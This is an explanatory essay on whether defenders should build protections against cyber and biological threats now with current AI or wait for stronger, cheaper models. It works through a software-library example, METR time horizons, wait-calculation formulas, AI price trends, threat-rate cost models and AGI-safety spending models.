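# Building Defenses Now with Weaker AI or Waiting for Stronger AI to Build Them

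## What is the choice between building defenses now and waiting?

AI systems can already do part of the work of protecting people against cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and other dangers, and they get better at it every few months. Anyone planning a defensive project, meaning any work to prevent or limit a harm, therefore has to decide whether to start now or wait. Next year's AI will probably do the job better and more cheaply, so work done now may be wasted. But if they wait, the danger may arrive before next year's AI has finished the job.

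### A library to harden

Suppose a small team maintains a software library, a package of ready-made code that other programmers build into their own products. The library moves data across the internet, and copies of it run in phones, cars and bank servers. A real library of this kind, curl, has many bill 
ions of installations, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* by its lead developer, Stenberg (2026). Many products can depend on a single component, and a flaw in that component can affect all of them. The programming language PHP, for instance, powers nearly 70 percent of all websites, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026).

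It is December 2026, and the team wants to harden its library by finding and fixing its flaws and rewriting the riskiest parts in a safer programming language. AI systems would do most of this work. The team buys this AI labor as computing time and measures it by how long a skilled person would need to do the same job. The team can start in January 2027 with the models now on sale, or wait until January 2028 and use the models on sale then.

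People who discuss this choice often speak of "weak" and "strong" AI, but both words depend on the date. The models of January 2027 are weak only compared with those of 2028, and a team facing the same decision two years ago would have thought them very strong.

### What better AI speeds up, and what it may not

Better AI speeds up the thinking and coding, which includes reading the library, finding flaws, writing repairs, and rewriting modules. The team then has to test the result on the many devices that use the library, get approval from the companies that ship it, and get it installed on each machine. Throughout, the team also has to persuade people, since nobody is obliged to accept an update. Better AI may help little with testing, approval, installation, or persuasion.

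Experience in 2026 suggests that checking and repairing flaws already takes longer than finding them. In April, the AI company Anthropic and about 50 partner organizations began using a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic's public count, relayed by Openwall (2026), was 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects. Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them, about 6 percent. The share is low partly because the effort was new, and maintainers may have repaired some flaws without Anthropic's knowledge.

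Stenberg describes receiving the same flood of reports at curl. Each report takes the maintainers hours or days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. Few include a fix, although fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. GitHub and Microsoft tried filtering AI findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes their pilot, which reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

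A finished repair can still fail to reach users. Bressers's *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026) explains how Nisimi, a security researcher, looks for "backport gaps", which are repairs that exist in developers' working copy of the code but are missing from a released version. These delays are becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to release a patch.

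Better AI could speed up more of the work. Deciding whether a bug is a security flaw takes thinking, and Stenberg finds current AI weak at understanding security context, so a better model could take over some of that assessment. It would do much less for a hospital that can take its machines offline only twice a year.

The lead time of a project is the calendar time from starting it to having it in use. Its fixed time is the part that better AI does not shorten. Suppose thinking and coding would take six months with January 2027 models and one month with January 2028 models, while testing, approval and installation would take nine months either way. A team that starts in January 2027 would have its defense in use at the start of April 2028, after 15 months. A team that starts a year later would have it in use at the start of November 2028, after ten months. The later team's AI does its part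 six times faster, but the lead time is only a third shorter because nine months of it are fixed.

Whether a seven-month difference matters depends on the threat date, which is when attackers can first use the capability that the defense is meant to counter. For the library, this might be when criminals can get AI that finds and exploits the library's flaws without expert help. If that happens in June 2028, only the team that started early will have finished in time. If it happens in 2030, both teams will have finished, and the one that waited will probably have paid less.

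Defenders may also get a head start, which is the time between defenders and attackers gaining the same AI capability. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview to give them a head start in securing software before attackers had equally good models. If work on a defense cannot begin without the new capability, the defense's whole lead time has to fit within the head start.

### How fast AI is improving

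The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times professionals on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of success rate against human time and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

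In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), or grows tenfold in a year. The pace seems to have quickened, since in January METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series of models and 131 days for those since 2023.

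The trend is more certain than any single estimate of the time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked an earlier version of the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

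Forecasts become outdated quickly at this pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra recounts guessing in mid-January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours, with very wide error bars, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

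A time horizon is easy to misread. A model with a 27-hour horizon does not spend 27 hours on a task, and METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that people can hand over. METR (2026) points out in a January note on the measure's limits that a model needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human effort.

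METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured how much faster people work with a newer model. Researchers randomly assigned people to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is one task in one small trial, but the library team needs this kind of number, and they can't get it from a horizon. An earlier METR trial, which Ajeya Cotra described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, even found that software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, though she did not expect that to last.

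A time horizon doesn't include the cost of computing time either, so a newer model could have a longer horizon and cost more to run. It also leaves out the hours the team spends checking results, and a success rate of 50 percent implies a lot of checking. METR's January note says that some work, where errors are serious and hard to detect, is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. Security repairs probably often need a success rate close to that.

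The figure also comes from tidy software tasks with clear answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its office, including the two that lead its own capability index, and none met its standard for an employee. The same multiple of the horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold rise next year may therefore bring more or less new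 ability than the last one did.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could divide them up. Searching a library for flaws is largely this kind of work, and current models are already good at it. Rewriting a module without breaking the programs that depend on it is much more of a single connected task, so another year of growing time horizons should help more with rewriting than with searching. The team might reasonably start searching for flaws now and leave the rewriting until models improve.

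### The case for each answer

The best argument for starting now is that early work may be the only work ready in time. If the threat arrives sooner than the team expected, an excellent rewrite that is still in testing will protect nobody, and buying more AI labor at that point will not recover the fixed time. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that when AI advances quickly, even a small speed-up could matter a great deal, because a protective capability might then arrive before the dangerous capability it counters.

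People who favor waiting argue that in 2028 the team may pay a fraction as much for better code, and will have seen how attackers actually use AI, which it can only guess at today. Early work also risks obsolescence, which means losing its value because later AI makes it unnecessary or trivially cheap to repeat. Worse, an early design can outlast its usefulness through lock-in, where thousands of products come to depend on the 2027 version and replacing it becomes too expensive. Some jobs would even finish sooner if they started later, because the tools keep improving. A wait calculation finds the start date that gives the earliest finish. In the invented example, the team should start at once, because the coding takes six months today and a year's delay can't save more than that.

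Most of the disagreement is about quantities. A threat that is expected soon favors starting now, as does work that takes a long time no matter how capable the AI is. Waiting looks better when thinking and coding make up most of the cost and are quickly getting cheaper.

The team could also take a middle course by preparing now for stronger AI to build later. It could write a specification, a precise statement of what the library must and must not do, so that anyone can check a future rewrite against it. It could also persuade the companies that ship the library to take updates faster. The team would then have finished part of the slow human work by the time better models arrive.

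AI companies plan to rely on future AI systems to work on their own safety problems. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role as the systems improve. Much of that work might happen during crunch time, the possibly short period when AI is speeding up AI research but humans can still control it.

The philosopher Toby Ord asked this question about human labor in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He wanted to know when an hour of work does the most to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He thought direct work on a distant danger is usually worth more later, when people can see the danger better and have better tools, while building up skills, money and supporters is worth more early. He made an exception for work with "serial depth", where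 each stage must finish before the next begins, like the stories of a skyscraper. Ord was thinking in decades, and cited a survey whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt considered the question for AI applications in March 2025. They thought that deliberate effort might bring some protective applications forward by only weeks or months, and others, which the market neglects, by years. They also accepted that some current work would soon be obsolete, and advised against doing it when people could realistically wait and get it done later with little effort.

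## When does waiting finish a job sooner?

In the late 1990s, a group of astronomers at the University of Arizona asked when to buy a computer for a very long calculation. Computers were improving so quickly that a machine bought later could finish the calculation before one bought immediately. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) treats the question partly as a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

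Suppose the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, as in one version of Moore's law. If a calculation would take 40 months on today's machine, an astronomer could wait two years, buy a new computer, and finish at about the same time as a colleague who started at once. A shorter wait would beat both. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best wait is one year. The new machine then needs only 26 months, so the job finishes about three months sooner than if it had started at once. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes soonest if it starts immediately.

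Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked the same question about a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometers per second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto, the trip would take 12,000 years, and a faster ship would overtake the travelers long before they arrived. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his answer that, if growth continues at about 1.4 percent a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, when the journey will take 145 years. Travelers who leave before then will be overtaken, and waiting any longer will only delay arrival. Kennedy's "incentive trap" is the temptation to put off the voyage forever because a faster ship is always coming.

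In another of Kennedy's examples, which the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams quotes, speed doubles every century and the travelers wait 690 years so that the voyage takes only 100. They arrive after 790 years, ten years later than travelers who leave in year 635 and spend longer on board. (The two examples fit together if the 1.4 percent is growth in available energy. Speed rises with the square root of energy, so it would double about once a century.)

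In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) redid the calculation with vehicle speeds that double every 15 years but can't keep doubling as they approach the speed of light. He found no reason to wait once a ship can reach its star within about 22 years.

### The rule

Suppose a job would take a time T at today's speed, the speed of the tools doubles every d, and whoever does the job must keep the tools they start with. After a wait of s the tools are 2^(s/d) times as fast, so the job takes T × 2^(−s/d). Counting from today, it finishes at:

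finish = s + T × 2^(−s/d)

Each day of waiting delays the start by a day. Waiting saves a lot of time at first and then less and less, because each doubling halves a job that is already shorter.

To find the best wait, compare what one more day of waiting costs with what it saves. It costs a day. It shortens the job by a fraction (ln 2)/d of its current length, where ln 2 is about 0.69 and d is in days. The two are equal when the job's current length is d/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. If the job already takes less than that, the team should start now. If it takes longer, the team should wait until better tools have cut it to exactly d/ln 2, which happens at:

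s = d × log2(T × ln 2 / d)

This explains the numbers above. When the doubling time d is 18 months, d/ln 2 is 26 months. It is about 22 years when d is 15 years, and about 144 years, Kennedy's journey time, when d is a century.

Suppose an AI project would take 24 months if started now (T), and d is 3.6 months, METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon. This is only an illustration, since no source shows that defensive work speeds up at that rate. Then d/ln 2 is 5.2 months, and the team finishes soonest if it waits about 8 months before starting. It would finish about 13 months from now instead of 24.

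The time saved by waiting depends heavily on the doubling time. If the speed of defensive work doubled every year, the best wait would be a little under six months, and the job would finish after 23 months, only one month sooner than without waiting. If it doubled every 18 months, the team should start at once.

In the invented library example, the coding time fell from six months to one over a year. That implies a doubling time of about 4.6 months, which puts the threshold at 6.7 months. Six months of coding is below that threshold, so no delay would finish the job sooner.

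The formula also implies that, for any doubling time, the best wait is at most T/e, or about 37 percent of the time the job would take today. Waiting a year for stronger models can therefore be the fastest plan only if the job would take at least 2.7 years now.

T also shrinks when workers can share the job, and a team can run many copies of an AI model at once. If four copies split the 24-month job evenly, it would take six months, and the best wait would fall from eight months to about three weeks. The wait calculation therefore matters more for rewriting the library, which has to be done largely in sequence, than for searching for flaws.

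### Changing tools on the way

A team that works with AI can usually switch to a new model the day it comes out, unlike a starship crew, which can't fit an engine invented on Earth after it leaves. This difference changes when waiting finishes a job sooner.

Ethan Mollick applied the wait calculation to his own work in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. He had spent nearly a decade helping to build games that teach business skills, along with software toolkits for making them, then found that chatbot prompts could do much of what the custom software did. "We could have waited," he writes, but adds that he could not have written the prompts without first learning how to build the games. A reader replied that the comparison with starships fails because people already working on a project can adopt each new model and keep their data, tests and understanding of the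 problem.

If a model twice as fast as the last comes out every 3.6 months, a team that starts the 24-month job now finishes after 10.5 months. It gets through 3.6 months' worth of the job before the first release and another 7.2 months' worth before the second. The remaining 13.2 months' worth takes 3.3 months at four times today's speed.

If the tools improve continuously instead of in steps, the work done by time t, measured in months of work at today's speed, is (d/ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1). Setting that equal to T gives:

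finish = d × log2(1 + T × ln 2 / d)

With the same numbers, the job is finished in about 9 months, four months sooner than a team with fixed tools could manage even with the best start date. The table compares the two cases for different start dates.

| Months before starting | Finish with fixed tools (months from now) | Finish when the team can upgrade (months from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 9.0 |
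| 4 | 15.1 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| 18 | 18.8 | 18.7 |

If the team can upgrade to stronger AI partway through, waiting never finishes the job sooner, because any work the team does early is work no one has to do later. The trap Kennedy described occurs only when upgrading is impossible.

But starting now saves only a little time compared with a short wait. A team that waits four months finishes only about one month later than a team that starts today. In those four months, the early models complete only a quarter of the job, and the models available near the end can do that quarter in about a month. Starting now also costs more money, because the team does the early work before prices fall.

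The calculation also assumes that researchers can switch models without losing any benefit. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, an essay on planning AI safety research, quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess about a year with AI that speeds up work threefold, followed by a year with AI that speeds it up tenfold. He thinks researchers might lose half the benefit to delays in adopting the new systems, the extra burden of safety precautions, and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. The essay suggests postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI agents can carry out detailed plans for them. It also recommends building the surrounding systems early, so that researchers are ready to use better models when they arrive.

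### Which defensive projects are like the starship?

If the team starts searching the library for flaws in January, it can upgrade to a new model in February without losing what it has already found. The same is true of sorting bug reports and writing tests. The wait calculation gives no reason to delay work like this.

Some other projects commit to a design early. Once a factory is producing a security chip, a better AI model can't improve the chips already made. Changing a vaccine candidate after human trials begin usually means repeating some of them. These projects resemble the starship only in that they can't easily benefit from advances made after they start. The formula assumes that better tools would have made the rest of the job faster, whereas starting these projects later mostly gives a better design. A planner would need to know how much better the design would be, and the formula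 doesn't measure that.

In many projects, some choices can change along the way while others are hard to revise. When the library team rewrites a module, it can change models every month, but it may have to keep the structure it chose at the start. Training an AI model is also this kind of project. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked when a company should start training a model to get the most computation for its money by a fixed deadline. As before, the answer is to start when the time left is d/ln 2. The price-performance of chips was doubling about every 2.5 years, so if only chips improved, the best run would last about 3.6 years. If training methods improved too, it would last 1.2 years.

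A company with a growing budget can keep adding newer chips during a training run, which removes the reason to wait for more money. But it may be unable to change the training method once the run has begun. Sevilla and colleagues added a case in 2026 in which chips, budgets and methods all improve and the company can upgrade its chips during the run. They found that the best run then lasts about 10 months, compared with 3.6 years if methods don't improve. So one part that improves quickly and can't be replaced during the run is enough to bring back a strong reason to wait, even when the team can upgrade everything else. A later estimate by Epoch AI, with newer growth rates for chips and methods, puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

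The library team can divide the rewrite into modules and finish them separately. If each module takes less than d/ln 2, the team loses nothing by starting the first one now, and it can use a newer model for the next. This works only if the modules are fairly independent. If the first module fixes an interface that all the others must use, starting it now commits the team to that interface for the rest of the rewrite.

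### What if progress is not steady?

All of this assumes that the tools' speed keeps doubling on schedule. Kennedy thought growth was resilient because it combines progress in many separate fields, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the overall rate much. He concluded that it would be wrong to delay departure in the hope of a breakthrough. He also pointed out that if the growth rate changes, leaving earlier may turn out to be better.

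The history of transport gives reason to doubt that speeds grow so smoothly. Heller's doubling time of 15 years comes from fitting a curve between a steam locomotive of 1804 and the Voyager 1 probe in 2015. He notes that speeds jumped whenever a new technology arrived, and that small changes in the assumed growth rate greatly change the predictions. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) made the more damaging point that Voyager 1 left Earth in the 1970s, so nothing in the forty years since supports the curve. Another commenter wrote that each technology improves rapidly and then levels off, and that chemical rockets are now near their limit.

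The pace of AI has also changed, and METR's estimates during 2026 suggest that it has sped up so far. Kennedy's argument from many separate fields also seems weaker here, since a few companies build the leading models and a single new training method could affect all of them. His advice still seems right for breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. But if a model twice as fast is scheduled for release in a month, and the team can't switch later, it should wait for that model if the job would take more than two months with today's.

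A wrong forecast of how fast AI will improve may do little harm. Suppose the team with the 24-month job and fixed tools waits 8 months because it expects speed to double every 3.6 months. If doubling takes twice as long as expected, the team finishes after 19 months in total, and 8 months was still close to the best wait. If doubling takes half as long, it finishes after 9 months, less than a month later than under the best possible plan. The team loses much more time if the tools never improve again, because it then finishes after 32 months instead of 24.

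A team with enough money can protect itself against a stall in AI progress by starting now and starting again if much better tools arrive. If progress stalls, the first attempt finishes at month 24. If progress continues, the team abandons that attempt at month 8 and finishes at month 13 with the new tools, losing only what it spent on the first attempt. Kennedy made a related suggestion for civilizations that can afford several launches. They could send ships at different times, so that each crew would expect either to find people at the destination or to have others following close behind.

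The calculation also assumes that progress happens whether or not anyone starts. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that if everybody waited for faster computers, the sales that pay for faster computers would collapse. A single library team needn't worry about this, because general AI models will improve without its business. But a specialized tool, such as software for testing repairs on old hospital equipment, might hardly improve until somebody starts using it.

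## How do falling costs and an uncertain threat date change the answer?

A team that can switch to new models partway through a job never finishes sooner by waiting, but it may save money. Whether the saving justifies going unprotected depends on how fast the cost falls, how likely the threat is to arrive during the wait, and how much damage it would do.

### A simple model

The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. A defense costs C today, and its cost falls at rate g. The threat arrives at rate h per year, so h = 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance in any given year. If the threat arrives before the defense is in place, it causes a loss L. The defense works as soon as the team buys it.

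A short delay saves money at the rate g × C. It also exposes the team to an expected loss, the size of the loss times its chance of happening, which builds up at the rate h × L. Waiting therefore pays at first only if:

g × C > h × L

Suppose the defense costs $100 million, h is 0.1, and the cost halves every year, which makes g about 0.69. Waiting one month saves about $5.6 million. If the loss would be $1 billion, the expected loss from waiting that month is about $8.3 million, so the team should start now. If the loss would be $500 million, the expected loss is $4.1 million, so waiting a month is worthwhile.

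It doesn't stay worthwhile for long. Each further month saves less than the one before, because the price is already lower, while the danger is about the same. The best time to buy is when the two are equal, after a wait of:

wait = ln(gC / hL) / (g − h)

For the $500 million loss, the best wait is 6.6 months. If the cost halves every four months instead and the loss is $1 billion, the first month of waiting saves $16 million, but the best wait is still only 4.4 months. By then the cost has fallen to $46 million, so further waiting can save much less.

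The table adds the purchase price to the expected loss for each case.

| Cost halves every | Loss if undefended | Best wait | Total if starting now | Total with best wait | Total after waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1 billion | none | $100 million | $100 million | $145 million |
| 12 months | $500 million | 6.6 months | $100 million | $95 million | $98 million |
| 4 months | $1 billion | 4.4 months | $100 million | $83 million | $108 million |

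In the second case, the team gains only $5 million by choosing the best date, so its choice of date within the first year hardly matters. In the third case, a short wait helps more, but waiting a year is worse than not waiting at all, even though the price has fallen by seven-eighths by then.

An even faster fall in cost wouldn't justify a much longer wait. With a $1 billion loss and the other numbers unchanged, the best wait is at most 4.6 months, whatever the value of g. If the price falls very quickly, the team gets most of the saving after a short wait.

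The formula ignores interest and assumes that the team buys the defense on the planned date even if the threat has already arrived, perhaps to prevent further attacks. If the team would instead cancel the purchase, the best waits become 8.0 and 4.5 months, and the team should still start now in the first case.

### How fast is the price of AI falling?

For a project's AI labor, the natural proxy for g is the rate at which the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the price has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, a 75 percent score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model released in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6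 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it. A team whose work has only just become possible can therefore save the most by waiting a few months.

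Other estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that costs fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, counting all the text a model generates to answer a question. They attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that a figure similar to the 3-fold one is close to the rate of efficiency gains in training models, which is some reason to think that the algorithmic part of the decline is real technical progress.

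In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies bill their customers, halved every 1.1 years for economy models but showed no clear trend for flagship models.

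These studies partly measure different things. Roodman looks for the cheapest model that can reach a given score, which is useful to a buyer willing to keep switching models. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell only about half as fast when the data included models that were never the best value. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding benchmarks that might have appeared in the models' training data changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

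The next table shows the simple model's results for each rate, assuming a $1 billion loss and a defense whose entire cost falls at that rate.

| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, fixed benchmark score | 13-fold | 4.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed benchmark score | 5-fold to 10-fold | 3.8 to 4.5 months |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | none |
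| Du, economy-model tokens | 1.9-fold | none |
| Zhu, per completed task | no fall | none |

The estimated rates of decline differ enormously, but when the danger is fairly high, they change the best wait by less than five months. If the threat has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year, the best wait is about 15 months at Roodman's rate and 33 months at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate. At this lower risk, the slower decline gives the longer wait, because the savings take longer to arrive and waiting for them is less dangerous.

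The last row of the table may be the most relevant to a defensive project. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because newer models reason at greater length and use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. A team's bills may not fall at all if it always wants the best model, but a team with a fixed job should do better if it moves to cheaper models once they are good enough.

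Benchmarks also differ from protecting real systems. Of the benchmarks in these studies, SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from software projects, is the closest to hardening a software library. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its price fell 4.7-fold a year, but they had only 13 data points, and their margin of error includes the possibility that it didn't fall at all. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking, and a person to approve the result, and expected that cost to fall much more slowly.

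Suppose AI labor makes up $30 million of the $100 million project, and the rest pays for testing and installation that don't get cheaper. Even if the price of AI labor falls 13-fold a year, waiting at first saves money at a rate of only $77 million a year, less than the expected loss of $100 million a year, so the team should start now. In this example, waiting is better only if AI labor is more than about 39 percent of the cost.

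Prices can also fall for reasons other than technical progress. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists several cuts, including one of 80 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna about a month after OpenAI announced the model. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the decline investors are paying for, since AI companies run at a loss. Buyers still benefit from subsidized prices, but if subsidies are driving the decline, a team that waits for the next cut depends on the companies' finances as well as their engineering.

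### The same progress brings the threat closer

The model's biggest weakness is that it treats g and h as separate. An AI system that finds and repairs flaws more cheaply can probably also help attackers find and exploit them more cheaply. A planner who assumes very rapid progress when estimating the savings can't also assume the danger will stay at today's level.

If the threat rate doubles each time the cost of the defense halves, the best wait for the $500 million loss falls from 6.6 months to 3.1. For a $1 billion loss with costs halving every four months, it falls from 4.4 months to 2.2. The rule for the first month doesn't change, because it depends on today's risk, but waiting stops being worthwhile sooner.

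A planner can easily miss how much a rising risk shortens the best wait when the current danger is low. If h is 0.01 today and stays there, the best wait in the last example is almost 18 months. If h doubles every four months, the best wait is about nine months. In that case, the team should buy while the annual risk is still below 5 percent, which may be well before it has seen any attack of the kind it fears.

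Nobody knows how closely h follows AI capability. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents have stayed flat since the release of Fable 5, which is some evidence against a rapid rise in h. But only a few months have passed, and a count of ordinary incidents is weak evidence about rare and very damaging attacks. Defenders have also been using the new models, so a flat count could mean that attack and defense improved together.

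### What if nobody can agree on the loss?

A planner can estimate L for a flaw in business software from repair bills and lost sales. There is no agreed figure for an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI, but often the planner doesn't need one. The condition for starting now is that L exceeds g × C / h, so people only have to agree on whether the loss is above or below that number.

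If costs halve every four months and h is 0.1, the threshold is about $2.1 billion. At an assumed $10 million per life, that equals about 210 deaths, fewer than any serious pandemic would cause. If h is 0.001, the threshold rises to about $208 billion, or 21,000 deaths. People who disagree widely about the value of preventing human extinction could still agree that it exceeds both thresholds, and they are more likely to disagree about h.

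This approach fails when a limited budget must cover many possible catastrophes. If L is treated as infinite, the model implies that every defense should start at once, whatever its cost, which doesn't help a planner choose between them. The planner can instead compare risks directly. In the first example, a month's delay frees $5.6 million and adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of an undefended catastrophe. The delay makes sense only if spending that $5.6 million elsewhere can reduce the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by more than 0.8 points.

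Planners also disagree about whose losses count. In a working paper on when to develop superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes a "person-affecting" view, which values outcomes by their effects on particular people rather than by how many future people will exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent would set L far higher and accept much more delay and expense to avoid that loss.

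### How quickly should a fund spend its money?

Several people have modeled a similar choice about when to spend charitable money on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In these models, waiting helps because unspent money earns a return, rather than because AI labor gets cheaper.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) imagined donors who decide once a decade how much of their money to spend on safety research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, they benefit from whatever money is left, though each extra dollar is worth less than the last.

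If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within about 30 years, annual spending under the donors' best plan peaks at about 3 percent of their capital. If the median arrival date is ten years away, spending starts at 5 percent a year and drops to 1 or 2 percent after the first decade. If it is 100 years away, the donors should spend nothing for the first 50 years and about 1 percent a year after that.

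William Kiely objected in the comments to counting the money left over. He argued that if safe AGI leads to an enormously valuable future, donors should maximize the chance of getting there, whereas under this model they accept a little more risk of extinction in return for more savings. Dickens replied that an earlier version maximized that chance and also favored faster spending when AGI was near, but with a much larger share spent each decade. The case for spending faster when AGI is near therefore seems fairly robust, but the low percentages depend heavily on the debatable assumption that leftover money should count.

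Another commenter, Alex HT, thought skilled people were scarcer than money. Dickens answered that nobody can store labor, although people can spend time training others. When he adjusted the numbers to reflect this, with a 20 percent return on building up the workforce and a median date of 2050, the best plan was to spend all labor on building up the workforce until 2050. AI labor is partly like human labor and partly like money. A team can't store this year's computing time, but it can save the money and buy better AI labor next year, if enough is for sale.

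Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, arrived at much higher spending rates. In their model, one fund controls all the money committed to the problem, about $4 billion. It can buy research or influence over AI developers, both of which lose value over time. Each extra dollar spent in a year achieves less than the last, while unspent money grows by 20 percent a year at first and more slowly later. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so spending makes little difference when preparation is very poor or already very good.

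"The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work" concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and up to 35 percent if AGI is near and making it safe is hard. It estimated that they were actually spending at most 3 percent. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030, the best average rate for the rest of the decade was between 25 and 35 percent a year, depending on how hard it is to make AGI safe. With a median of 2050 and medium difficulty, it was about 10 percent.

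One reader objected that other funders and AI companies would react to what the fund did, which makes the problem a game between several players rather than a single planner's calculation. He also found errors that he thought made the numbers unreliable, including a result that depended on whether money was measured in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that this error did not affect the main results, which assumed no last-minute spending. Another reader doubted there were enough good projects to absorb so much money and suspected that lavish spending would damage the funders' reputation.

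These spending rates have another problem when applied to AI labor. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model treats AI capabilities and safety research as independent, so AI doesn't make the research cheaper. If prices stay the same, a fund that earns 20 percent a year can buy 1.2 times as much next year. If the price of AI labor falls 13-fold over that year, the fund can buy almost 16 times as much of it. This favors saving money to buy AI labor later much more strongly than these models do, at least for work that a fixed level of AI can complete. The argument doesn't apply to money spent on persuading governments or training people.

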